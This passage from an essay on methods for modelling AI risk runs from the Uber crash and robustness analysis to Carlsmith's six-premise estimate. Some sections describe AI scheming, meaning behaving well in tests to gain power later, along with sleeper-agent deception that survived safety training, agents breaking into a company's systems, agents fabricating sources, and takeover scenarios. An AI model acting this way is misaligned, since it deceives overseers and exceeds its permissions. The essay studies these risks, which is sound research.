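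Analysing real-world interactions is also difficult in practice, because developers put the same general-purpose model into more products than anyone could analyse. Dobbe sees this as a reason to use narrower, simpler systems where lives are at stake. That seems sensible for a hospital choosing software, but it is less useful to a government worried about a model that millions of people already use.

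### A crash in Tempe

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare technical descriptions of AI safety problems with what went wrong in real deployments. One of their cases is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber was testing self-driving software in a Volvo SUV, with one operator in the driver's seat to take over when necessary. Shortly before 10 p.m., a woman began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no pedestrian crossing.

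The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the next few seconds from the car's data. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" before classifying her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's design made no allowance for people walking across the road outside a pedestrian crossing. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

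The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they had programmed it to hold off emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. By then the car could no longer avoid the crash within Uber's braking limit, and the engineers had programmed it to sound an alarm and slow down gently in that situation. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. By a rough calculation, steady braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from the moment of the prediction would have reduced the impact speed to below 20 mph.

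Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber had disabled both while its software was driving. The operator looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds, and for 34% of the whole drive. Raji and Dobbe note that Uber's managers could have checked recordings of operators' behaviour but rarely did.

Someone analysing only the model would have found the misclassifications and recommended a better classifier. That would have been good advice, but Uber was running the test because it expected errors like these. To explain why an expected error killed someone, we also need to consider the one-second delay, the disabled brakes and the distracted operator. The engineers could accept the delay because they were relying on the operator. She had stopped watching, as people often do when a machine has worked well for a long time.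 The NTSB calls this automation complacency.

Because operators can become complacent, engineers can't simply multiply the operator's failure rate by the software's. Suppose the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and an alert operator misses one in 10. If their errors are independent, together they miss one in 10,000. But if the operator trusts the software and misses half the hazards it misses, together they miss one in 2,000. Now suppose engineers halve the software's error rate and the operator stops watching. The combined rate is still one in 2,000, so people are no safer than before. These numbers are invented, but they show how an improvement measured by testing the software alone can disappear once an operator relies on it.

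Raji and Dobbe slightly overstate their case when they say the NTSB gave Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and blamed those three on the company's safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's actions and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB's chairman came closer to their reading when he called both the software's and the operator's failures "symptoms of a deeper problem", as Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture* reported.

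People who prefer to isolate effects can reply that a better classifier would probably have saved the woman's life, whatever Uber's culture was like. They can add that investigators can always list many causes after an accident, which doesn't show that anyone could have identified the important ones beforehand. The second point is fair, but an engineer could have asked before the test what would happen if the software made a mistake while the operator was looking away.

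The other cases vary in how well they support the argument. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car but had come to rely on it too much, much as happened in Tempe. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented its developers from using patient records, so they relied on guidelines and journal articles. Then regulators approved an important new drug based on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. That failure was mostly a data problem, which a technical analysis might have caught. Raji and Dobbe chose their cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often the surrounding system is to blame.

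### Deployment and adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument to AI as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, not when researchers develop it. A better model has little effect until somebody builds a product with it and organisations change how they work, which can take decades. After Edison opened his first central power station, electricity took nearly 40 years to show up clearly in productivity figures, because owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines.

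Their phishing example shows why they look beyond the model. An attacker can ask an AI model to summarise someone's public profile, and then to write a persuasive email to that person. A marketing department might ask for the same things. The harmful plan exists only in the attacker's code, so a developer can't prevent the attack by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they also work against phishing emails written by people.

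Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world to make more. They question how such a system would be given that much power. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for some quickly would soon be sent for repair. Companies and regulators demand good performance in minor tasks before they allow a system to do important ones, so a system that takes orders too literally should fail early.

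This is a serious challenge to models that contain only an agent and its goal, but one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples counts against it. Epic, a health software company, made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, and hospitals adopted it. It then missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave doctors too many false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. So the tool partly relied on doctors having already made the diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example to explain why adoption in medicine is slow, but it also shows that a faulty system can pass its tests and reach patients.

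A system that behaves well in tests in order to gain power later would be harder to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have seen some deception in leading models, but treat it as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect deception. They may turn out to be right, but we can't judge this from the history of electricity, because dynamos didn't behave differently when inspected. Harm can also happen before deployment, as when AI agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test in July 2026.

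The essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and it doesn't claim to predict what comes after the world it describes, in which AI is much more advanced than in 2025 but people remain in control. It also makes predictions that could prove it wrong, including that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, and that it won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If AI does much better at either, past technologies become a worse guide to it.

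Analysts who include real-world interactions still reach different conclusions about how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative and worry more about inequality and the concentration of power. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* takes extinction seriously, and other analysts fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose control as institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. They disagree about how well existing institutions would cope.

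### The philosophical version

Some philosophers of science doubt that studying a part in isolation can tell us much about the whole, even in principle. Nancy Cartwright borrows an example from Otto Neurath, in which the wind carries a thousand-dollar bill across St Stephen's Square in Vienna. Nobody can predict where it will land. Most physicists would say that the laws of physics determine its path but the calculation is too hard. Cartwright replies that the evidence for those laws comes from special arrangements, such as a vacuum chamber or the solar system, where a few causes operate steadily and little else interferes. She sees no good evidence that the laws also fully determine the bill's path.

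Few physicists would agree with Cartwright, but one can accept a weaker version of her claim without giving up on physics. The weaker version is that a result obtained in a special arrangement needs a further argument before anyone applies it elsewhere. Cartwright allows that some causes have stable *capacities*, meaning that they contribute the same thing in new surroundings. Gravity, for example, still pulls on a banknote while the wind blows it about. Anyone who derives a tendency to seek power from a model of an ideal agent is relying on that tendency to be stable in the same way when the agent also has to deal with competitors, supervisors and a legal department.

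Mazviita Chirimuuta's *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) raises a similar worry about experiments. In the early twentieth century, physiologists hoped to explain behaviour as a combination of simple reflexes. Charles Sherrington, who did much of the best work on reflexes, admitted that the simple reflex was a convenient fiction, because the parts of the nervous system all affect one another. Later researchers found "simple cells" in the visual cortex. Simple models describe fairly well how these cells respond to bars and stripes on a screen, but do less well when the animal looks at natural scenes. Chirimuuta warns that a simple model may succeed partly because the experimenter has simplified the brain's situation, and that people then mistake the model for a description of the brain in general. She doesn't want neuroscientists to stop simplifying.

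Collin Rice argues most directly against isolation in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*. He thinks many of the best scientific models can't be split in the way Mäki and Strevens suggest, into a part that is true about what matters and false assumptions about the rest. For example, physicists use mathematics that assumes infinitely many particles to explain the sharp change when water boils. A kettle contains a finite number, and for any finite number the same mathematics gives a very steep change but never a perfectly sharp one. The false assumption is part of the derivation, so removing it changes the rest of the explanation.

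If Rice is right, a modeller can't defend a two-company model of an AI race by saying that it gets the rivalry right and only the background wrong, because the false assumptions about the background may also have changed how the rivalry works. But this gives little support to including everything in the model. Rice still holds, as he did with Batterman, that a heavily distorted model can explain a real system if there is a good reason to expect the system to behave the same way. On his view, a model that adds regulators and users is still distorted and still needs such a reason, and Bonini's paradox suggests that the more detailed model would be harder to check.

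## The case for using many models of differing realism

If every model of a complicated system distorts it, an analyst can build several that distort it in different ways and look for conclusions that follow from each of them. The ecologist Richard Levins made the classic case for this in the 1960s.

### Generality, realism and precision

In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) first considered building a complete model of an ecosystem. He guessed that it might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, many of which would each take a lifetime. The computers of the time couldn't solve the equations, and he thought a solution would mean nothing to us anyway.

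Biologists have to simplify, and Levins argued that no manageable model can maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Fishery biologists give up generality. They measure the few things that matter to one stock of fish over a short period and get precise forecasts that apply only to that stock. Physicists who move into ecology tend to give up realism, and write equations for predators and prey that ignore time lags and overcrowding. Levins preferred to give up precision. His graphs showed only whether one quantity rises or falls with another, and his conclusions were comparisons, for example that species in unpredictable environments should tolerate a wider range of conditions than species in predictable ones.

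Work on AI risk includes rough examples of models that lack generality, realism or precision but have the other two. A test of one AI system in one product can be realistic and precise, but it covers only that system. A theorem about ideal agents is general and precise but unrealistic. The claim that competition makes companies cut corners on safety is general and fairly realistic, but it doesn't give the size of the effect.

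Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, denied that the trade-off is unavoidable. One of their examples starts with a population that grows at a constant rate, dN/dt = rN, and adds a term for crowding:

dN/dt = rN + αN²

The longer equation covers every case the shorter one does, because α can be zero, and it also covers crowded populations, so it seems both more general and more realistic. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that he had never denied that a poor model can improve in every respect at once. The trade-off, he said, applies to models that are already good. He added that including α takes work, because a biologist has to go out and look for crowding, and he asked why anyone would ever stop adding terms if extra terms always helped.

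### Robustness analysis

Any result from a simplified model may depend on the simplifications. Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that make different simplifying assumptions, and trusting a result more if it follows from all of them. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Philosophers call this method *robustness analysis*.

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates it with a model that the mathematician Vito Volterra published in the 1920s. Predatory fish had become more common in the Adriatic during the First World War, when there was less fishing. Let V be the number of prey and P the number of predators:

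dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here r is the rate at which prey multiply, m the rate at which predators die, a how readily predators catch prey, and b how many new predators each catch supports. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a for predators and V = m/(ab) for prey. With the made-up values r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, both averages are 10.

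Suppose that fishing, or a poison, kills both species at a rate of 0.2. That lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, so the average number of predators falls to 8 and the average number of prey rises to 14. For the same reason, a pause in fishing helps the predators.

This result could be an accident of a very simple model. But if the model has room for only 100 prey, the same poison still raises prey from 10 to 14, while predators fall from 9 to about 7. Weisberg also lets predators get full, and the result still holds. In the original model, the two populations also rise and fall for ever, but these endless cycles disappear as soon as crowding limits the prey. A biologist who had studied only the first model could not have told which of the two results to believe.

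### When every model shares a mistake

Orzack and Sober also attacked robustness analysis itself. They argued that if we know at least one of the models is true, then anything that follows from all of them is true. But if we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any is true, their agreement doesn't establish the conclusion. Modellers who use deliberate simplifications are nearly always in one of these last two situations.

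An invented example shows how this could happen in AI risk. Three analysts want to know whether there would be fewer serious incidents if engineers halved the failure rate of AI systems from 2% to 1% a year. Each assumes that 100 systems are in use.

One analyst treats failures as independent and calculates that incidents would fall from 2 a year to 1. Another assumes that each failure causes another 0.5 failures on average, which doubles both figures. A third adds human operators, who catch 50% of failures now but would monitor safer systems less closely and catch only 30%. The models make different assumptions about how failures spread and how people behave, but incidents fall in all of them.

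However, safer systems are also more attractive to buy. Suppose companies respond by using 300 of them.

| Model | Incidents a year now | Safer, 100 systems | Safer, 300 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Failures that spread | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Operators who relax | 1 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Incidents now rise in every model. The analysts agreed only because all three held the number of systems fixed, and ten more models with the same assumption would have given the same result.

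Levins's answer to Orzack and Sober fits this case well. He divided each model into a core, which all the models share, and a variable part, which differs from one to the next. If the result follows from the core whichever variable part we attach, we have good reason to think that the core produces the result. To believe the result itself, we also need observations that support the core. The three analysts have learned that safer systems mean fewer incidents if the number of systems stays fixed, whether or not failures spread or operators relax. They still have to find out whether the number will stay fixed. They can also calculate that incidents rise if the number more than doubles in either of the first two models, or grows by more than about 43% in the one with operators.

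Weisberg likewise treats a robust result as an "if ... then" statement. In his account, the modeller finds a result that several models share, identifies the common structure behind it, interprets that structure as something in the world, and then checks what would break the connection. Our confidence in the statement comes from past success in describing similar systems with the same kind of mathematics, not from agreement among the models. Analysts of AI risk have much less experience with equations for advanced AI than ecologists have with equations for populations, so on Weisberg's account they should put less trust in a result that survives the same procedure.

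The dispute continues. In 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued that a mathematical derivation is a tautology, so learning about one shouldn't change a perfect reasoner's beliefs. Aki Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, a paper due to appear in 2026, replies that real modellers aren't perfect reasoners. They don't know beforehand which assumptions a result depends on, so they learn something when one turns out not to matter. But he accepts that what they learn isn't evidence about the world, and that a robust result still needs such evidence.

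### Choosing the model that fits

Levins looked for results that hold in many models. The economist Dani Rodrik (2015), in *Economics Rules*, puts more emphasis on choosing the right one. He sees economics as a collection of models, each suited to some settings, and complains that economists too often look for one that suits them all. In a competitive labour market, for instance, a minimum wage above the going rate reduces employment, but where employers have the power to hold wages down, a modest minimum wage can increase it. Neither model is wrong, so an economist who advises a particular town has to find out how much power its employers have. A review from the Cato Institute quotes Rodrik as saying that the key skill is to move back and forth between the candidate models and the real world.

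*Modeling model selection in model pluralism* (Grüne-Yanoff and Marchionni, 2018) describes how Dani Rodrik would have economists choose among models. The economist first lists plausible models, then looks for their critical assumptions, meaning those that would change the conclusion if made more realistic. A tax on cigarettes raises their price whether there are five tobacco companies or eight, so the exact number isn't critical. The economist then checks whether the critical assumptions are close enough to the truth in this case, whether the model's mechanism is at work, whether its main predictions come true, and whether its side predictions do.

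Some of these checks are impossible when a situation has no precedent, but others could still show some models to be wrong before any disaster occurs. In the earlier model, AI companies cut safety testing in response to one another. Nobody can check in advance whether the cuts end in catastrophe, but an analyst with access to the companies could find out how much each one shortens its testing when a rival does, and whether managers do it because of the rival. The analyst could also use the companies' records to check the model's side prediction that testing periods shrink after a rival's launch.

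A model can pass these checks and later stop fitting. In *Second thoughts on economics rules*, Rodrik says this happened in macroeconomics. Models that assumed well-functioning financial markets may have done reasonably well in the 1990s, but they were largely irrelevant once the financial crisis struck. Older Keynesian models became useful again, and he thinks economists should have switched to them. Companies, too, may behave quite differently than they do over an ordinary product launch if they believe that the next system will decide the whole contest, but analysts have no older model of that situation to switch to.

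Rodrik concedes that his method may not rule out enough models. He still sees some benefit, because people who argue with models can at least agree on what they disagree about. For AI risk, it seems sensible to keep every model that passes the available checks and to prefer precautions that work tolerably well in all of them. This is robustness analysis again, so an untested assumption shared by the remaining models would weaken it.

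### A ladder of climate models

Climate scientists also use many models, but some arrange them in order of complexity. In 2005 Isaac Held, in *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling*, argued that his field was building ever more detailed simulations without understanding them. When two detailed simulations give different results, comparing them rarely shows why, because they differ in too many ways. Held wanted models ordered from simple to detailed, so that researchers could see what changes as they add or remove each major source of complexity.

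One ranking of climate models by realism puts a 1956 model that treats the atmosphere as two layers of dry air near the bottom. A more realistic model adds water vapour, which releases heat when it condenses. To isolate the effect of that heat, the modellers ignored the effect of vapour and clouds on radiation and made the surface the same everywhere. They ran the model with three different rules for how moist air rises, and each produced a distinct pattern of tropical rain. Full simulations, with continents, oceans and ice, are at the top.

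Held considered whether scientists could skip models of intermediate realism by testing each component of a full climate simulation separately. This works well for the component that calculates how radiation passes through clear air, because scientists can compare its results with laboratory measurements. It doesn't yet work for rising moist air, because experts disagree about how to represent it. Modellers therefore tinker with the whole simulation, and Held thought that understanding the simpler models better would make the tinkering less random.

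Held also thought the field had too many simple models, few of which more than two or three people had examined closely. Biologists had made faster progress by concentrating on a few organisms, such as the bacterium *E. coli* and the fruit fly. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, cited Held and noted a growing emphasis on a hierarchy of models as the only way to connect theory with realistic simulations. Held admitted that, with a few exceptions, climate scientists hadn't been very good at building one.

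Using a hierarchy of models is harder in AI risk than in climate science. Climate scientists know most of the physics that connects their simple models to their realistic ones, and they can compare the most realistic models with the actual climate. Even so, Held envied biologists, because evolution had produced a ready-made hierarchy for them to study, from bacteria through flies and mice to humans. Much of what biologists learn from a simple organism applies to its more complex relatives.

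### Model organisms of misalignment

Some AI researchers have borrowed the biologists' method. A *model organism of misalignment* is an AI system that researchers deliberately make misaligned in one way to study it. In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and three colleagues argued that an AI takeover would probably require several failures at once, so researchers should first produce each failure separately and later combine them.

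In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how researchers could use this approach to study scheming. To scheme, an AI has to understand that it is in training, care about what happens afterwards, and behave well during training because that will help it gain power later. Researchers can test these components separately in artificial conditions, then gradually add realism. They might start by telling a model that it is in training and giving it a long-term goal. Later they could let the model work out its situation from ordinary documents, and see whether long-term goals arise without being deliberately instilled.

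Hubinger and colleagues proposed experiments across a spectrum of realism. At one end, researchers train or prompt a model directly for the bad behaviour. At the other, they train it much as a company would train a real product and see whether the behaviour appears. If researchers try hard to produce deception and can't, that is good news, but they learn little about ordinary training if they succeed. Deception that appears in realistic training is strong evidence of danger, but researchers who don't find it may have missed the conditions that produce it.

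Made-up numbers show how lopsided this can be. Suppose a researcher starts with a 50% belief that ordinary training can produce deceptive models. When she trains for deception directly, she expects to get it 95% of the time if that belief is true and 80% if it is false. In a realistic test, she expects to see deception 30% of the time if the belief is true and 1% if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives her new degree of belief:

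| Test | Deception appears | No deception appears |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers train for deception | 54% | 20% |
| Realistic training | 97% | 41% |

Experiments that fall between idealised models and real-world interactions show how hard it is to make a model misbehave. If it is easy, the failure is more likely to arise by accident. Researchers can also deliberately make a model deceptive and test remedies on it, as Hubinger's team did in 2024 with "sleeper agents" whose deception persisted despite safety training.

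The comparison with biology is weaker in one respect. Mice and humans share many biological mechanisms through evolution, but a model that learned deception from its trainers' examples may work differently inside from one that developed it without being taught. Making the models gradually more realistic helps, since researchers can check whether both kinds respond to the same remedies, but they need an example of the untaught kind to do this.

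### Agents in groups

Most model organisms also consist of a single AI system, so they can't show harms that arise among several. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) extends the method to groups. Waites observes that human institutions have different people do the work and check it, and limit who can see what, rather than relying on everyone being trustworthy. He built a group of AI agents that is organised in the same way and writes documents.

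One agent, the Composer, writes a draft. The Corroborator checks the draft's claims against the sources. The Critic judges the quality of the argument, and the software blocks it from opening the sources. A draft has to satisfy both reviewers.

Waites reports on 474 small writing tasks. The system completed 69%, and successful tasks took an average of 4.3 rounds of drafting and review. The Corroborator classified 52% of the documents it reviewed as fabricated, and quality scores rose by 79% between first submission and acceptance. In one case, Waites asked the system to write a literature review from raw search transcripts, which it couldn't do honestly. Over five rounds it went from making things up to refusing and suggesting alternatives, although nobody had instructed it to refuse.

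These results don't yet show that the separation of roles was responsible. Waites describes his case studies as illustrations, "not controlled experiments". A single agent might also have improved by revising its own work four or five times, and some rise in scores would be expected when a draft must satisfy reviewers before it counts as finished. The 52% is the Corroborator's own verdict. All the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models, so the Corroborator may have missed the same errors as the Composer, much as the three analysts overlooked the same assumption. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under Waites's direction, as he explains at the start.

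Researchers could use the set-up for a proper experiment, though, by running the same tasks with and without the Critic's access to the sources, or by telling the Composer in half of them that nobody will check its work. If the Composer invents more when it expects a check, the Corroborator is less useful than a test of it alone would suggest, for the same reason that a complacent operator can cancel out the benefit of a better self-driving car. A completed task cost 29 cents on average, so researchers could afford to repeat the comparison hundreds of times, which nobody can do with a real company or ministry.

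## Can the parts of AI risk be analysed separately?

Anyone who studies one part of a system by itself assumes that the other parts barely affect it. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, worked out when this assumption is reasonable. He imagined a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls divide it into rooms, thin partitions divide each room into cubicles, and at first the temperature varies widely between cubicles.

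Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a temperature difference between cubicles in the same room halves every ten minutes, and a difference between rooms halves every two days. After two hours, a 20-degree difference between neighbouring cubicles has halved twelve times and is too small to notice, but a 10-degree difference between rooms is still 9.7 degrees. So someone who wants to know this afternoon's temperature in one room can ignore the rest of the building. Over the next two weeks the rooms even out as well, and she needs only one thermometer per room to predict that change.

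Simon called a system like this *nearly decomposable*. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. This requires the links within parts to be much stronger than the links between them. If the walls between rooms were as thin as the partitions, nobody could study a room alone, even over a short period.

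Separability is a matter of degree, and *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences* (2012) describes a continuum from fully decomposable systems to systems that can't be decomposed at all. Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of imaginable systems, but he thought they were common in nature and society. He also wondered whether we overlook systems that aren't nearly decomposable because we can't understand them.

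The building is an easy case because temperature differences shrink by themselves. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises the objection that small differences grow in chaotic systems, which makes it hard to separate one part's influence from another's. A weak link between parts can then have a large effect, as when one driver's light braking causes a traffic jam.

Two of Simon's remarks about society suggest that AI could make it harder to analyse in separate parts. He thought that departments in an organisation act like the walls of his building, partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time. AI systems don't have that limit, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a system at once. Simon also noted that consumers are an exception in the economy because they have strong links to most industries. If companies in every industry rely on the same few AI models, those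 models will be another exception.

### Six premises and one number

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to break AI risk into parts. It splits the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that can plan and understand what power would do for them.

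| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that sometimes would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
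| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the resulting figure of about 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, are enough to double the 5% figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his answer ranged from 1% or less to about 40%.

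The method itself is sound. The probability that two things both happen is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

This holds however closely A and B are related, so Carlsmith's premises don't have to be independent. But he has to estimate each probability assuming that all the earlier premises are true, which is hard.

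To judge the fifth premise, we have to imagine that companies have already deployed AI systems that did a trillion dollars of damage. Governments would have had a clear warning, and Carlsmith thinks they might respond with recalls, new laws or bans. But he adds that an adequate response would probably have to deal with at least one of the causes: alignment is difficult, the incentives are strong, and many different companies are in a position to take the risk. If the second, third and fourth premises are true, things have already gone badly on these points. Carlsmith says that such a future is hard to analyse in detail because it contains so many actors and feedback loops, all of which his 40% estimate has to cover.

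### Five steps with a common cause

An invented example shows how large the error from analysing the parts separately can be. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps. The world is equally likely to be "hard", where each step has a 90% chance of happening, or "easy", where each has a 30% chance, so each step has a 60% chance on average. Within either kind of world, the steps are independent.

An analyst who treats the steps as independent overall multiplies 60% by itself five times and gets 7.8%. The true figure is the average over the two worlds:

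(0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) / 2 = (0.590 + 0.002) / 2 = 29.6%

Nearly all of the risk comes from the hard world. Correct conditional probabilities would give the same answer without mentioning hard and easy worlds at all:

| Step | Chance on average | Chance given that the earlier steps happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 89% |
| All five | 7.8% | 29.6% |

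But to fill in the last column, the analyst has to notice that after four bad steps in a row, the world is about 99% likely to be hard. Few people would raise their estimate from 60% to 89% by instinct. Carlsmith lists the difficulty of imagining such updates as a possible source of bias in arguments with many steps.

Ignoring a common cause can also make the risk look too large. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that Carlsmith's list makes catastrophe look hard to reach, because six conditions must all hold before it happens. He proposed treating catastrophe as the default and listing the things that must all go right to avoid it. Suppose there are five of these, with the same probabilities as before. If they are treated as independent, humanity has a 7.8% chance of survival and the risk is 92%. Including the common cause, which nearly quadrupled the risk in the first version, here raises the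 chance of survival to 29.6% and lowers the risk to 70%.

### Putting the links back

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that most published estimates of AI risk overlook dependencies like these. One of their examples is a model that treats phishing attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. An attacker whose first 100 attempts fail will design the next one differently, so the model underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

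They recommend *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams whose arrows show which events affect the probability of others. The five-step example is a small Bayesian network, with an arrow from the kind of world to each step. Another of their tools, the *copula*, keeps each event's own probability and separately describes how the events depend on each other. If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the copula determines how often both fail, which is 1% of the time if they fail independently and 10% if they always fail together.

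Touzet and colleagues also discuss Elija Perrier's proposal to combine copulas with *Markov chains*, in which each step depends on how the previous one turned out. A simple Markov chain would correct part of the error in the five-step example. Each later step has a 75% chance if the one before it happened, so the chain gives 0.6 × 0.75⁴, or 19%. This is much better than 7.8% but still misses a third of the risk, because the analyst takes only the previous step into account at each stage.

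An analyst who makes no assumptions about how five yes-or-no events depend on one another has to estimate 31 separate probabilities. The model with hard and easy worlds requires only three: the chance that the world is hard, and the chance of a step in each kind of world. Having fewer probabilities to estimate helps a lot when data are scarce, but the analyst must first guess the common cause correctly. Touzet and colleagues accept that the arrows in a Bayesian network are a strong assumption that is difficult to check.

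They also argue that analysts should work out causal pathways before estimating anything, and they praise a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues for doing both. The framework multiplies the chance that an AI capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that harm follows, using broad bands instead of precise figures. It also covers how a harm might spread or grow, for instance because many systems have the same flaw.

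Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps pathways for six risks. Chin classifies biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, environmental damage and a sudden AI takeover as linear, meaning that one thing leads to the next. The other two, war arising from an AI race and gradual loss of control, are non-linear because they depend heavily on feedback and unforeseen combinations. Yet the pathway Chin describes for gradual loss of control runs in one direction: capable AI spreads, it displaces workers, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive.

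Chin still finds such pathways useful because they show where somebody could intervene. For gradual loss of control, the chances to intervene come mostly late in the pathway, since nearly everyone wants the capable AI it starts with. Chin analyses the six risks independently but admits that real ones are far more interconnected. For example, an AI race might lead an authoritarian government to launch an AI-assisted cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons.

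### Structure and parameters

Froolow, a modeller with a background in health economics, criticises analysts of AI risk for putting great effort into a model's parameters, such as the probability of each premise, and very little into its structure, meaning what the model contains and how its parts fit together. Froolow found almost endless ways to estimate parameters but only one published structure, Carlsmith's.

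To show that this matters, Froolow changed one structural assumption by adding a race between catastrophe and a solution to the alignment problem, which Carlsmith's premises don't include. Suppose the best guesses are 2055 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, but each date is equally likely to be ten years earlier or ten years later. There is then one chance in four that the solution arrives in 2050 and the catastrophe isn't due until 2065. Someone who compares only the best guesses will miss this and conclude that the solution comes too late.

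Froolow did this properly, with a simulation based on a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. The estimated risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, although the probability of each step stayed the same. Some of this fall occurred because other disasters, such as a nuclear war, happened first in the simulation, so humanity's prospects improved by less than these figures suggest.

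The fall of about a third in Froolow's example is worth knowing about, but Carlsmith's answer moved much more when he changed only the parameters. Froolow's example therefore supports giving structure as much attention as parameters, but doesn't show that structure matters more. The five-step example supports that claim better, because adding a common cause changes the answer almost fourfold while the average chance of each step stays at 60%.

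Froolow also concedes that a more detailed structure brings new ways to be wrong. The simulation treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, an assumption that Carlsmith's simpler model does not make. The one-in-four chance in the example above has a similar weakness, because it depends on the two dates being unrelated. If fast AI progress brings both forward by ten years and slow progress delays both by ten, the solution is five years late every time.

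Specialists can also split a problem into pieces that no longer fit together. In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, divides any account of AI catastrophe into a development model, which explains how people build a powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI causes a catastrophe. He says both must describe the same kind of AI.

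He gives examples where either the development model or the risk model is missing. A classic risk model describes an AI that maximises a fixed goal and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. This suggests remedies, such as building AI that maximises less single-mindedly, but without a development model nobody can say how likely such an AI is. Large language models seem a plausible way for developers to reach powerful AI, but this alone doesn't explain what would go wrong or how to prevent it.

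It would be a mistake to fill the gap with an estimate about a different kind of AI system. Suppose one specialist gives a 70% chance that language models lead to powerful AI, and another gives a 50% chance that a goal-maximiser would seize power. The product, 35%, isn't a meaningful estimate of risk, because the two figures describe different systems. Shah's own proposal describes one system throughout. Developers train a neural network on many tasks until it acquires general skills. Then something in the world changes, such as a pandemic, and the system adapts competently but stops doing what people want. He added that the field didn't yet have compelling models of either half.

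### When the economy, culture and the state all change at once

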